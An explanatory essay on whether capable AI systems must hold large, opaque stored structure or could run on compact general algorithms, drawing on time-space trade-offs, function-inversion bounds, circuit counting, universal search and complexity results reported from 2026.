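# Compact general algorithms versus large stored memory in capable AI systems

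## What is being traded for what?

In computer science, a time–space trade-off is a choice between computing an answer when it is needed, which takes time, and storing it in advance, which takes memory. Programmers choose according to which they can better spare. A similar choice arises in artificial intelligence. The most capable AI systems are neural networks, made up largely of many billions of stored numbers, and researchers can explain only fragments of what those numbers do. Some people think these systems have to be large, because answering hard questions quickly requires a lot of stored specialised material. Others think a compact general algorithm could do the same work at a practical speed, and that present systems are large because nobody has found it. The disagreement matters to anyone who wants to inspect an AI system or prove something about its behaviour, because both might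 be far easier with a compact one.

### Multiplication by procedure and by table

The school method of multiplying two whole numbers, each n binary digits (bits) long, multiplies every digit of one by every digit of the other and adds up the results, which takes about n² elementary steps. A program for it needs a few dozen instructions, and the same instructions work for numbers of any length.

The alternative is a lookup table, which stores the answer for every input, so the only computation is finding the entry. Each number can take 2ⁿ values, so the table has 2²ⁿ entries, and each entry needs 2n bits to hold a product. A lookup takes about 4n steps, 2n to read the input and 2n to copy out the answer, if we generously assume that a memory of any size can find an entry in the time it takes to read the address.

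| Length of each number | Steps by the school method | Steps by the table | Size of the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 64 | 32 | 131 kilobytes |
| 16 bits | 256 | 64 | 17 gigabytes |
| 32 bits | 1,024 | 128 | 148 billion gigabytes |
| 64 bits | 4,096 | 256 | about 5 × 10³⁹ bytes |

At 64 bits, the table is sixteen times as fast as the school method, but it would weigh about two trillion tonnes if each bit took up one atom of silicon.

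Most methods used in practice combine a table with a procedure. Children memorize the products of single digits and use a procedure for larger numbers, and a program can do the same with larger blocks. If it splits each 64-bit number into 8-bit blocks, 64 look-ups in the 131-kilobyte table replace the 4,096 single-bit products, a 64-fold reduction for very little storage. Using 16-bit blocks reduces the count by another factor of four, to 16 look-ups, but multiplies the storage by 131,072, to 17 gigabytes. *What's the smallest possible LLM?* (Sloan, 2025) raises the same question about language models with a smaller example, the squares of the numbers from one to ten, and notes that many video game programmers preferred tables to doing the arithmetic.

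Comparing the table with the school method exaggerates the table's advantage, though, because mathematicians have found much faster procedures. The best take on the order of n log n steps, which for very long numbers is not many more than it takes to read the question. The claim that speed requires storage is therefore about every short procedure for the task, including those nobody has discovered yet.

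### Four quantities that people confuse

Program length is the number of bits needed to write down a procedure. Stored structure is information in place before a question arrives, such as a table, a program's built-in data or a network's weights. Working memory is the scratch space the machine uses while answering, and running time is the number of steps from question to answer.

A short program can write out a huge multiplication table by going through all pairs of numbers and recording each product. The length of the shortest program that produces an object is the object's description length, or Kolmogorov complexity. A multiplication table has a tiny description length, however large the table is.

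Working memory is also easy to confuse with stored memory, because complexity theorists call it "space". A theorem about space counts the cells that a machine writes on during a run, excluding the program and any data built into it. By that measure the multiplication table uses almost no space, although it is by far the largest object in the example. A proof that some computation can be done with less working memory therefore puts no upper or lower bound on the number of weights a model needs. The theory that does apply to weights deals with advice, which is stored structure prepared in advance, with unlimited effort, to speed up later queries.

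A neural network turns numbers that encode an input into numbers that encode an output, through a long series of multiplications, additions and simple cut-offs. The constants in those multiplications are called parameters, or weights. During training, a program feeds in one example after another, measures the error in each output and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Using the finished network is called inference. A language model is a network that predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. In the simplest design, each weight is used in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so the number of weights determines both how much the network stores and how long it takes to process a token. Other designs use only some of the weights for each token, so processing time depends less on the total number of weights.

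Training amortises computation, doing much of it once so that each later answer needs less. It resembles filling in a table, except that the training examples cover only a tiny fraction of the questions people will later ask. Developers can also make the opposite trade, using more computation per answer in place of storage. Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Each token of that reasoning requires another pass through the weights, and the text written so far serves as working memory, so running time and working memory grow while the weights stay the same. Testing compact models that reason at length is one way to find out how much storage extra running time can replace.

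### The argument for large, opaque models

A "frontier model" is one of the most capable models of its day.

1. A frontier model has to answer questions from very many domains at a speed that its users will accept.
2. Many of the answers depend on facts that no amount of reasoning could supply.
3. Many other answers would follow from a short general procedure, but only after a computation too long to repeat for each question.
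4. So the model must hold a large store of facts and of results worked out beforehand.
5. Results that help in one domain seldom help in another, so the store is a collection of many separate pieces, and it has no much shorter description that works as fast.
6. People understand a large object, or prove things about it, by way of a description much shorter than the object.
7. Therefore frontier models must be large, specialised and hard to inspect.

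*Glass box learners want to be black box*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, makes a similar argument, which its author labels "intuitive speculation with scattered mathematical justification". The author thinks that a fairly short algorithm for intelligence can exist, but that it would start as a simple "kernel" and then learn and modify itself until it looked like noise. One reason given is Shane Legg's theorem that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to some level of complexity must itself be about that complex. Another is that a perfectly compressed file has no pattern left in it, so if understanding is a form of compression, a mind full of deep knowledge would look random to anyone who couldn't decode it.

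The multiplication table is opaque for the opposite reason. It is nearly all pattern, so a reader who knows the school method of multiplication doesn't need the table. A store that looks like noise can't be replaced by anything shorter, and the argument above holds only if the store is of this kind. If a frontier model's weights are more like the multiplication table, the model's current size may not mean that it will always be hard to understand.

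### Three claims inside the argument

The argument runs together three claims that can be true or false separately.

The facts claim is that a capable system must store many facts that it could not derive. For example, no reasoner could work out from first principles that trains on a certain railway line leave every ten minutes from five in the morning until midnight, so someone has to supply that information. This one rule replaces a list of more than a hundred departures, and the next train is easy to work out from it. A system that knew the timetables of a thousand such railway lines would need a thousand separate facts, but it would not need precomputed results, and the full list of departures could be shortened a great deal without any loss of speed.

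The speed claim is that a system must store many results it could derive, because deriving them each time is too slow. Early home computers had processors without a multiply instruction, and their programmers often did store results. They could avoid storing a full table of products by storing a list of quarter-squares instead. The product of a and b equals (a + b)²/4 minus (a − b)²/4, so the list gives any product with two look-ups and a little adding and subtracting. For 16-bit numbers, the list takes about half a megabyte, while the full table takes 17 gigabytes. Every entry follows from the rules of arithmetic and is stored only for speed, but most of the full table is unnecessary.

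According to the incompressibility claim, what a capable system stores could not be made much shorter and still work as fast. This limits waste but implies nothing about how much the system stores. For example, a thousand-bit sorting routine that is already in its shortest fast form satisfies the claim, though it contains no facts about the world and no precomputed answers.

The consequences depend on which of the three claims is true. If only the facts claim held, a designer could put the facts in a readable list and pair it with a compact reasoner. If only the speed claim held, the store might be enormous, but a sceptic could check any entry by recomputing it, and the short program that generates the store would also explain it. Only the incompressibility claim rules out a shorter equivalent, and it is hard to establish because a proof would have to exclude every shorter program of the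 same speed. A contributor to another forum discussion, *Is there a compute efficient algorithm for agency*, imagines someone announcing that image classification has "a simple core", and that a new algorithm exploiting it will match existing networks with one per cent of the memory. The contributor does not see why anyone would agree, but another participant replies that this sort of thing happens from time to time. That is only an impression, but it is a reasonable caution against treating the size of today's models as a law of nature.

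### The hope for a simple core

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff described a universal method of prediction. It considers every program that reproduces the data seen so far, gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), so that each extra bit halves its influence, and predicts by weighted vote. Given unlimited time and memory, the method comes to predict about as well as any computable method, as long as a computable process produced the data. Marcus Hutter later extended it from prediction to action in a theoretical agent called AIXI. Both definitions fit on a page, but neither can run on a real machine. They are strong evidence that general intelligence can have a short description if speed does not matter, but they do not address the speed claim. Researchers working on universal search are trying to close that gap by looking for general methods with guarantees on running time.

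Michael Nielsen argues from biology in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at roughly 125 million base pairs, each holding two bits. If half of that difference concerns the brain, the genetic difference between the two species' brains amounts to 125 million bits, about as much information as thirty copies of the King James Bible. Describing the brain's 100 trillion connections, with ten numbers for each, would take some 70 quadrillion bits, over half a billion times as many. The genome therefore cannot contain a wiring diagram and must instead specify a broad architecture and some principles of growth. Nielsen also cites a 2000 experiment in which Mriganka Sur's team rerouted signals from newborn ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. That region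 developed a rough version of the orientation map found in the visual cortex, which suggests that different parts of the brain learn by common principles, though the behavioural tests of the ferrets' sight were crude.

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, draws a much stronger conclusion from the same evidence. He regards the human cortex as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings, and infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that researchers have yet to discover. He guesses that a system built on it could reach human level after training on a single consumer graphics card. Nielsen is more cautious. He does not expect anyone to find a thinking program of under a thousand lines, but he recommends acting as though one exists because optimists try more things.

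The biological numbers are weaker evidence than they first appear because they measure the newborn learner. Even the whole human genome, at six billion bits, holds less than a ten-millionth of the information in the adult brain's wiring. Growth, chance and experience have to supply the rest. The genome's size doesn't show how much of that additional information an adult mind needs, or whether a shorter record of it would work as well.

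### The view that competence is mostly knowledge

The opposing tradition grew out of expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987; longer version 1991), Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum proposed the Knowledge Principle, the principle that a system performs at a high level primarily because of the specific knowledge it can use. They mocked the wish for a "Maxwell's Equations of Thought".

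Their main example was Dendral, a Stanford program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. For one compound of 20 carbon atoms, 43 hydrogen atoms and a nitrogen atom, geometry alone allowed 42,867,912 structures. Rules for how many bonds each atom can form reduced these to 14,715,814, and rules of thumb about mass spectra reduced them to 1,284,792. First principles of chemistry removed only a sixth of those. Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance, another kind of measurement, then left a single candidate. This last step used new data about the molecule as well as new rules, so stored knowledge explains only part of the drop from about a million candidates to one.

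Lenat and Feigenbaum make all three claims in the paper but don't separate them. They make the speed claim when they observe that people often regard knowledge as "Compiled Search", and that searching takes a lot of effort while storing the result takes little. Their example is the biochemist who designs drugs by crude rules because solving Schrödinger's equation for each molecule would take too long. They make the facts claim when they discuss language, where a reader has to know how many tyres a car has and who Reagan is. They come closest to the incompressibility claim when they assert that only a small part of knowledge can be made general without losing most of its power. They also list exceptions, including perception, movement and any task for which an adequate algorithm already exists.

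Still, they thought a mind needed to hold only a modest amount of knowledge. They estimated that all of common knowledge would fit in about a million "frames", or structured entries, and that writing it down would take two centuries of one person's labour and $50 million. Even at a generous ten thousand bits per frame, that is little more than a gigabyte, which would fit easily on a phone. Lenat was already directing an attempt to build such a store, called Cyc. He reported in *CYC* (1995) that a century of labour had produced about a million hand-written axioms of common sense, and that Cyc had inferred and cached millions more. The cached statements could all be derived from what Cyc already held, so it stored more results for speed than facts that people had typed in. Cyc never became the general intelligence that Lenat had hoped for.

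In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky took up the two traditions in a debate on the blog Overcoming Bias, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Their main subject was whether a single AI system might improve itself very suddenly. Hanson sided with Lenat on knowledge. By Hanson's account, Lenat had learned from his earlier learning program, Eurisko, that "architecture is overrated" and that AI programs learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later assessment of the debate, quotes the passage and adds that Hanson thought Lenat's approach promising. Yudkowsky pointed out that the human brain is only four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has mostly the same architecture, so a large gain in ability had not required a thousandfold increase in material. Hanson answered that this one comparison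 was far from enough to show that returns do not diminish. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he still held that intelligence consists of many tools, none of them fully general, and that most of the value lies in the more specific ones, as it does in industry and in living things.

Contributors to LessWrong later recast the dispute as a choice between one universal method and an ensemble of narrow ones. On the universal view, a system that gets better at prediction in one field should also get better in many others, while on the ensemble view each field needs separate work, so progress should be slower. In that discussion, a "compact" method is one without separate parts, and a method with a short description may not qualify. AIXI, for example, has a very short definition but works by combining every possible program. One reader objected that the scheme omitted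 general methods that build narrow ones as needed, and placed people somewhere between that kind of system and a fixed ensemble.

Neural networks look more like that third kind than what either side pictured in 2008. A commenter on the same assessment argued that Hanson's position implied that deep learning could not work, since each skill should have needed custom engineering. Deep learning did work, with a short training procedure that is much the same across fields, but the networks it produces are enormous. A reader of *Glass box learners want to be black box* asked whether the source code of an intelligent machine contains the fact that tyres are usually black. If it does, the code will be as complicated as the world. Otherwise the code defines a learning algorithm, which may well be simple and readable. But the algorithm that produced GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was also simple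 and readable, and no one could read the model's 175 billion weights.

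## How much stored data do the theorems say a fast program needs?

The speed claim is easiest to study in a task where a program could derive every answer, given enough time. One such task is function inversion, which cryptographers have worked on since 1980. A website usually keeps only a scrambled version of each password, made with a function f that is easy to run forwards and hard to run backwards. A thief who steals a scrambled version y wants a password x for which f(x) = y. The thief can run f as often as time allows, and can also prepare stored data, called advice, before stealing anything. If the advice takes up S bits and finding each password then takes T steps, theorists ask how small S and T can both be.

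Suppose there are N = 2⁴⁰ possible passwords, about 1.1 trillion, and the same number of possible scrambled versions. A full table lists a password for every scrambled version that has one. It takes up about 5.5 terabytes and gives each password in one look-up. Without a table, the thief may have to try all 2⁴⁰ passwords, which takes about thirty hours at ten million tries per second.

### Storing only the ends of a chain

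Martin Hellman found a method between these extremes in 1980. The program picks a starting number and applies f t times, using each result as the next input. It stores only the first and last numbers of the resulting chain. For example, suppose f takes 3 to 17, 17 to 8, 8 to 42 and 42 to 5. The table then holds only the pair (3, 5). To invert 8, the program applies f and gets 42, then applies it again and gets 5, which is a stored endpoint. It then replays that chain from 3 and gets 17, then 8, so f(17) = 8.

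The method works very well if f is a permutation, meaning that it never sends two inputs to the same output. About a million chains of a million steps cover all 2⁴⁰ values, so a million stored pairs and a million evaluations of f are enough. In general, S × T = N up to logarithmic factors, which are also omitted from all later figures for this problem.

Most functions do send some inputs to the same output, and two chains that reach the same number are identical from then on. Dinur and Golovnev (2025), in *Improved Time-Space Tradeoffs for 3SUM-Indexing*, explain how much this limits a table. A table of s chains with t steps each covers about st numbers, so a new chain of t steps has a chance of about st²/N of running into an old one. Once st² reaches N, most new chains merge with old ones and add little, even though the table covers only about 1/t of the N numbers. Hellman's remedy was to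 build t tables, each with a slightly different version of f, so that chains that merge in one table stay apart in another. Together the tables hold S = st pairs, and searching them all takes T = t² steps. Since st² = N, T × S² = N².

For 2⁴⁰ passwords, the balanced choice is about ten thousand tables, each with ten thousand chains of ten thousand steps. The thief stores about 10⁸ pairs, which take a gigabyte, and needs about 10⁸ evaluations per password, or eleven seconds, where an exhaustive search would take thirty hours. Building the tables takes about as long as one exhaustive search, but the thief does it only once. Password crackers use a variant called rainbow tables. Kuszmaul and Kuszmaul (2026), in *Dynamic and Optimal Function Inversion in the Small-Time Regime*, mention them as one reason websites now add random characters, called salt, to each password before scrambling it. The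 salt changes the function, so tables built for a different function don't work.

Hellman's analysis assumed that f behaves like a random function. Some functions send very many inputs to a few popular outputs, where the chains merge. In 1991 Amos Fiat and Moni Naor published a method that works for every function. It stores a random sample of inputs with their outputs, which includes the popular outputs, and then builds chains that avoid them. The trade-off is worse, T × S³ = N³, so the balanced choice rises to about 10⁹ stored items and 10⁹ steps.

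### The gap between the best method and the proven limit

In 1990 Andrew Yao proved that no method can do better than S × T = N. One way to prove this is by compression. If a short string of advice let a program invert f with very few evaluations, someone could use that string to write down f in fewer bits than a random function requires.

| Approach, for N = 2⁴⁰ | Stored items | Evaluations of f per answer |
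|---|---|---|
| Full table | 10¹² | none, one look-up |
| No table | none | up to 10¹² |
| Fiat and Naor, any function | 10⁹ | 10⁹ |
| Hellman, typical function | 10⁸ | 10⁸ |
| Yao's limit | 10⁶ | 10⁶ |

Hellman's method therefore uses a hundred times more storage and a hundred times more steps than Yao's bound requires, and nobody knows whether a better method exists. Corrigan-Gibbs and Kogan (2019), in *The Function-Inversion Problem*, compare the two for AES-128, a standard cipher with 2¹²⁸ keys. Hellman's method would need about 2⁸⁶ stored bits and as many steps to find a key, which is probably beyond any attacker. A method that reached Yao's limit would need 2⁶⁴ of each, which is dangerously close to feasible. Barkan, Biham and Shamir proved that Hellman's curve is the best possible for a class of methods that includes all the established ones, so improving on it would take a new kind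 of algorithm. Dinur, Golovnev and colleagues (2026), in *Function Inversion Reporting*, still start from the curves of Hellman and of Fiat and Naor.

A better algorithm or a stronger proof would narrow the gap. Corrigan-Gibbs and Kogan explain why nobody has found a stronger proof. They use a circuit model that Leslie Valiant introduced in the 1970s, with n input bits, n output bits and a row of w shared bits between them. Each shared bit can depend on all the inputs in any way, and each output can depend on all the shared bits and on d inputs of its own. Suppose the input is the complete list of f's values and the output is the complete inverse table. The shared bits then serve as advice, and reading the d inputs serves as evaluating f. Any such circuit therefore gives a method of inversion, so a proof that inversion needs noticeably more than √N of both advice and evaluations would also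 show that no such circuit exists with w and d that small. That would beat the best bound known for any explicitly described function. Circuit lower bounds of this kind are notoriously hard to prove, so the failure to raise Yao's limit is only weak evidence that Hellman's method can be improved.

Kuszmaul and Kuszmaul have matched Yao's limit for programs that must answer very quickly. Their structure takes about (N log N)/t bits and answers in about t steps, as long as t is no more than about log N/log log N. While building the chains, they choose a separate reshuffling for each output of f so that no two chains merge. Recording each choice takes about log log N bits, which is why the method can't shrink the table any further. For 2⁴⁰ passwords, t can be about seven, and the table shrinks from 5.5 terabytes to roughly 700 gigabytes if constant factors are small. Together, Yao's limit and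 this structure show that a program that inverts an arbitrary function in a handful of steps must store a sizeable fraction of the full table, and that about (N log N)/t bits is enough.

All these limits apply to programs that treat f as a black box, meaning they can run it but can't exploit how it works. If f adds one to its input, a program that can read f's code needs no advice.

### Shannon's count

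In 1949 Claude Shannon obtained a far larger lower bound by counting. He considered functions that take n bits and answer yes or no. Such a function has 2ⁿ inputs and two possible answers for each, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) functions. A circuit computes a function with gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Describing a circuit with s gates requires stating what each gate does and where its two inputs come from, which takes about 2 log s bits per gate. Half of that is redundant, because the gates can be listed in any order. This leaves about s log s bits for the whole circuit, so there are roughly 2^(s log s) circuits of that size. There are too few circuits to compute all the functions until s log s reaches 2ⁿ, which happens when s is about 2ⁿ/n. Most functions of 40 bits therefore need about 27 billion gates.

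This result is about incompressibility. A typical function has no description much shorter than its list of answers, so even a program with unlimited time must contain about as much data as the list. Storing the list therefore does not save computation, because no amount of computation could replace it.

We can also learn little from the count about tasks that people can specify. Each digit of the product of two 64-bit numbers is a function of 128 bits. Most such functions need more than 10³⁶ gates, but a circuit for the school method of multiplication needs about 25,000. Any task whose rules fit on a page is highly unusual, since there are far fewer pages of rules than there are functions. It might still need an enormous circuit, but showing that would take a proof about that particular task, which counting can't provide. Corrigan-Gibbs and Kogan point out that theorists had been looking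 since the 1970s for an explicit n-bit function that can't be computed by circuits with a number of gates proportional to n and a depth proportional to log n. No one had found one, although Shannon's count shows that nearly every function qualifies.

### Problems with more structure

The structure of the discrete logarithm problem lets a program run fast with less stored data. Each of N elements is a power g^d of one fixed element g, and the task is to find d from g^d. Much of modern cryptography relies on this being slow. *Non-Adaptive Cryptanalytic Time-Space Lower Bounds via a Shearer-like Inequality for Permutations* (Dinur, Keller and Marmor, 2025) reviews what is known about generic programs, which can multiply and compare elements but use no other information about them. Without advice, such a program needs about √N steps, or a million when N is 2⁴⁰. With advice, the trade-off is S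 × T² = N, so a program with ten thousand stored items needs about ten thousand steps. Researchers have proved that no generic program can do better. Storage still makes the program faster, but the balanced amount is ten thousand times smaller than with Hellman's method, because the program can use the rules of multiplication.

Their own theorem concerns programs that fix all their questions before they see the element whose logarithm they want. These programs need at least √N steps unless they have more than about √N bits of advice. The savings therefore depend on letting each step use the result of the one before. The same seems to be true of function inversion, where every worthwhile method known to Corrigan-Gibbs and Kogan follows chains one step at a time. In practice, this means extra processors can't shorten any one chain, although they can run many chains at once.

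Other problems have turned out to need less storage than seemed obviously necessary. In 3SUM-indexing, a program receives a list of n whole numbers to prepare, and later has to find two of them that add up to a given target. It can sort the list and check each number for a partner, which takes about n steps, or it can store all n² sums and look the target up. Goldstein, Kopelowitz, Lewenstein and Porat conjectured in 2017 that any program taking substantially fewer than n steps must store about n² numbers. Two groups refuted this within about three years. They noticed that finding the pair amounts to inverting the function f(i, j) that adds the i-th and j-th numbers, and applied Fiat and Naor's method for inverting functions. For a list of a million numbers, this gives an answer in about a thousand steps from about 10¹¹ stored items, a tenth of the full table.

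Dinur and Golovnev later improved part of the curve to T × S = n^2.5 by splitting f into about n smaller functions. For a list of a million numbers, a program that stores a hundredth of the full table can now answer in about 100,000 steps, down from a million with the best earlier method. Both methods are consistent with a more modest conjecture that S × T is always at least n². The proven lower bound on storage is far weaker, at about n^(1 + 1/T). This is n² for a program that looks in only one place, but for one that may look in twenty places, it falls to about two million items for the same list. Dinur and Golovnev say that proving much stronger bounds would take a significant breakthrough.

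*Recovery Beats Storage* (Carmel, Kosoburd and Krauthgamer, 2026) gives another example of storage that turned out to be unnecessary. In its version of the problem, each query specifies subsets of two prepared lists and covers many targets at once. The best earlier method stored long lists of pairs that could cause false alarms. The new method uses function inversion to recompute those pairs when needed, and it answers just as fast. For a million numbers and a mid-range choice of speed, this cuts the storage to about a quarter, again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

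### Doing the same work in less working memory

A theorem by Williams appears to help the case for compact systems. *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Williams, 2025) proves that any computation of t steps on a multitape Turing machine can be redone with only about √(t log t) cells of working memory. The best earlier result, from 1975, was t/log t. For a trillion steps, ignoring constant factors, the requirement drops from 25 billion cells to about six million. Multitape Turing machines are idealised computers with a fixed program and a few tapes that they read one cell at a time. Williams does not know how to extend the theorem to machines that can jump to any memory address, as real computers do.

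The proof cuts the computation into blocks of b steps. Working out what happens in one block requires only the results of a few earlier blocks: the one just before it, and those that last wrote on the stretches of tape it uses. Each of these depends on a few others, so the dependencies form a tree with the last block at the root and the input at the leaves. Storing a block's worth of results for each level of the tree would save no memory, so the proof uses an earlier method by James Cook and Ian Mertz, which uses the same memory for many intermediate results at once. This method needs room for only a few blocks, plus a little for each of the t/b levels. Larger blocks take up more room, but smaller ones make the tree deeper, and total memory is lowest with blocks of about √(t log t) steps.

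The simulation takes vastly more time than the original computation because the same early block appears in very many places in the tree, and the simulation recomputes it at each one. A computation of a trillion steps has about 160,000 blocks, and the number of nodes in the tree grows exponentially with the number of blocks, so the node count has tens of thousands of digits. The simulation is impractical to run, but Williams was interested in what it implies about the relation between time and memory, including that some problems solvable in n cells of memory need nearly n² steps.

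The theorem reduces the scratch space a program needs but not the program's length. If a chess program contains a terabyte of precomputed endgames, the simulation still needs that terabyte, and a model would still need just as many weights.

A follow-up paper, *Randomized, Quantum and Postselected Multitape Time in Deterministic Space t/√log t* (Daniel, 2026), extended the memory saving to randomized and quantum machines, though it reduces memory only by a factor of about √(log t), or six for a trillion steps. As a result, some problems solvable in n cells of memory cannot be solved by any such machine in substantially fewer than n√(log n) steps, even with advice several times as long as the input. This limit on how much stored structure can speed up computation relies on no unproven assumption, but it excludes only programs that do very little more than read the input.

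### Results found by AI in 2026

Because proven limits on time are so weak, theorists usually work from assumed ones. The best known was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with n on/off switches and a list of rules. Each rule lists up to three switches with a position for each, and a setting of the switches obeys the rule if at least one of them is in its listed position. The hypothesis was that any method of deciding whether some setting obeys all the rules takes at least 2^(δn) steps, for some fixed δ above zero. Hundreds of results about the difficulty of other problems depended on it. It is also the natural assumption to use in arguing that some answers take too long to derive each time they are needed.

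In October 2026 two AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, each published an algorithm that refutes the hypothesis. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain the idea behind one version with a puzzle of three switches. One rule requires switch 1 or 2 to be on, and the other requires switch 2 or 3 to be on. Because the rules share switch 2, multiplying the number of solutions to each rule gives the wrong total. The algorithm replaces switch 2 in the second rule with a blend of (1 − T) parts of switch 2 and T parts of switch 3. When T is 1, the second rule depends on switch 3 alone, and the puzzle splits into two separate parts with three solutions and one solution, for a total of 3 × 1 = 3. As T changes, the total follows a straight line with a slope of −2, so at T = 0 it is 5, the correct count for the original puzzle. Larger puzzles give curves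 instead of lines, and the algorithm needs more points to reconstruct them.

The running time is about 2^(n log log n/√(log n)), with an unknown constant in the exponent. For any fixed δ > 0, this is less than 2^(δn) once n is large enough. The improvement appears only for puzzles too large to matter in practice. If the constant were 3, the guarantee would beat trying every setting only for puzzles with more than 10¹²⁶ switches. Dias and Lima also worked out the constants in OpenAI's sharpest proof. For puzzles with a limited number of rules per switch, that proof guarantees a gain only when the total number of switches and rules, written in binary, has more than a billion digits. According to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), both companies state explicitly in their papers that nobody is meant to run the algorithms.

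*Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle and Subercaseaux, 2026) extended the result from 3-SAT to searches in general. If a machine can check a guess in t steps, an ordinary program can find a correct guess, or show that there is none, in about 2^(t/√(log t)) steps. This is slightly faster than exhaustive search for every such problem, but again only for extremely large t.

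Arguments from assumed hardness mostly survive with small changes. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose going back to an assumption from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis. It allows small savings like the new ones and excludes only running times of 2^(n^(1 − ε)) for a fixed ε above zero. They show that many of the old results still follow with slightly smaller exponents. For example, theorists used to conclude that finding a round trip through all n points of a flat map takes about 2^(√n) steps. They can now conclude that it takes more than 2^(n^c) steps for any c below one half, such as 0.49.

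Two other assumptions changed status in 2026. Carmel and colleagues report that the 3SUM Hypothesis is false. It held that finding three numbers among n that satisfy a + b = c takes about n² steps, and their algorithm takes about n^1.9992. For a billion numbers, that would save less than two per cent even if the algorithm had no extra overheads. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) lists a proof of the unique games conjecture among 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in early October. Many results on how hard it is to find even approximate solutions had rested on this conjecture. They now need only the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems with easily checked solutions cannot be solved quickly.

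Fortnow's list includes two results that bear more directly on time and memory. One is a method for multiplying n × n matrices (square grids of numbers) in about n^2.25 steps. The school method takes about n³, and the previous record was about n^2.37. The new method needs no stored table, so it is a good example of a speedup without advice. Neural networks spend much of their time multiplying matrices, so a practical version would make them faster without making them smaller. However, the exponent leaves out the constant factor that multiplies the number of steps, and large constant factors have kept the record-setting methods of recent decades out of use.

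The other result is about programs that use randomness and have only enough working memory for a few counters, known as logarithmic space. OpenAI's model proved that randomness reduces the memory such programs need by at most a constant factor. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) notes that the proof assistant Lean, a program that checks proofs, has verified the theorem, and that the previous best method for removing the randomness used about log^1.5 n cells of memory. Like Williams's theorem, this one is about working memory, not the length of the program.

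None of these results is known to make any program faster, and searches that were out of reach in 2025 still are. But two assumptions researchers had relied on for decades turned out to be false within one year, so an unproven claim that some answer can't be derived quickly deserves less confidence than it used to.

### When slow derivation makes storage necessary

A hard problem does not necessarily require a system to store the answers. There are vastly more 3-SAT puzzles with a few hundred switches than any memory could hold, and a solution to one seldom helps much with the next. A system that can't solve a puzzle in time will usually have to guess, approximate or give up. Storage helps only when many questions share the same slow work, as they do for the password thief, who inverts the same function every time. If the website adds a different salt to each password, the problem is as hard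 as before but the table is useless. The argument for large models therefore requires both that answers are slow to derive and that the questions people ask have enough in common for one store to serve many of them.

Theorems about running time also tend to leave out the length of the program. They describe how the time grows with the size of the input for a fixed program, so a terabyte of built-in tables counts as a constant. This is how Leonid Levin's universal search, a very short program, can match the fastest program for a large class of problems "up to a constant factor", although that factor can be astronomical. Only results that count advice separately, such as those on function inversion, measure how much storage a given speed requires.

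For black-box functions, those results prove the speed claim. To invert an arbitrary function on 2⁴⁰ values with a thousand evaluations per answer, a program needs at least about a billion stored items, and Hellman's method uses about 35 billion. No comparable theorem exists for understanding a sentence, planning a journey or writing a program. These tasks are not black boxes, and the history of 3SUM-indexing is a reason to be cautious about assuming they need large tables merely because nobody has found a way to do without them.

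Hellman's tables also show that a large store can be necessary for speed and still be easy to understand. Yao's limit means that a program that treats f as a black box could not do the job above as fast with a table much shorter than a billion items. But if f has a short definition, a page of code is enough to generate the whole table and explain every entry. One step in the argument for large, opaque models is that a store is hard to inspect if no shorter store works as fast. That step fails in the one setting where theorists have proved that the store must be large.

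## Can a short program be both general and fast?

Universal search, which Leonid Levin published in 1973, is a short program that works on any problem whose answers a computer can check quickly, such as factorising a number or proving a theorem. It runs every possible program on the problem, gives the shorter ones more time, and stops when one outputs an answer that passes the check. Its instructions would fit on an index card and are not specific to any problem. Unlike a password thief's tables, which take up a gigabyte and work for only one function, universal search needs no stored data, but it takes a long time to run.

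### The cost of trying every program

Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, sets out the search in rounds. In a round with a budget of t steps, each program of ℓ bits runs for t/2^ℓ steps, and then the budget doubles. The programs use a code in which no program is the beginning of another, which guarantees that their shares add up to no more than the whole budget. Suppose that some program A, of l(A) bits, solves problem x in T_A(x) steps, including the check. A's share is large enough once the budget reaches 2^l(A) · T_A(x), and all the earlier rounds together add no more than the last one. Up to a small constant factor, the time that universal search takes is therefore

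T_U(x) ≤ 2^l(A) · T_A(x).

The factor depends on the length of A but not on the problem x. If the best program for some kind of problem takes n² steps, universal search also takes a constant times n² steps, even if nobody has discovered that program.

The constant can be enormous. For a 100-bit solver, about as long as twelve characters of text, it is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. If the solver takes a millisecond to run, universal search may take 4 × 10¹⁹ years, roughly three billion times the age of the universe. If experience allowed someone to write the same solver in 20 bits, the constant would fall to about 10⁶ and the search would take about seventeen minutes.

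Better scheduling can't remove most of this slowdown. Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, notes that the slowdown can't be polynomial in the length of A unless P = NP. For any n-bit answer, there is a program only slightly longer than n bits that simply prints it. If the slowdown grew polynomially with program length, universal search would quickly find every answer of moderate length by reaching the program that prints it, so P would equal NP.

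### Shorter codes from earlier solutions

The length of A depends on the language it is written in, and a language can contain stored solutions. Chedid recalls Ray Solomonoff's 1985 proposal that a machine should keep its solutions to past problems and write new programs as lists of references to them. Each bit that a reference cuts from a program's length halves the search time.

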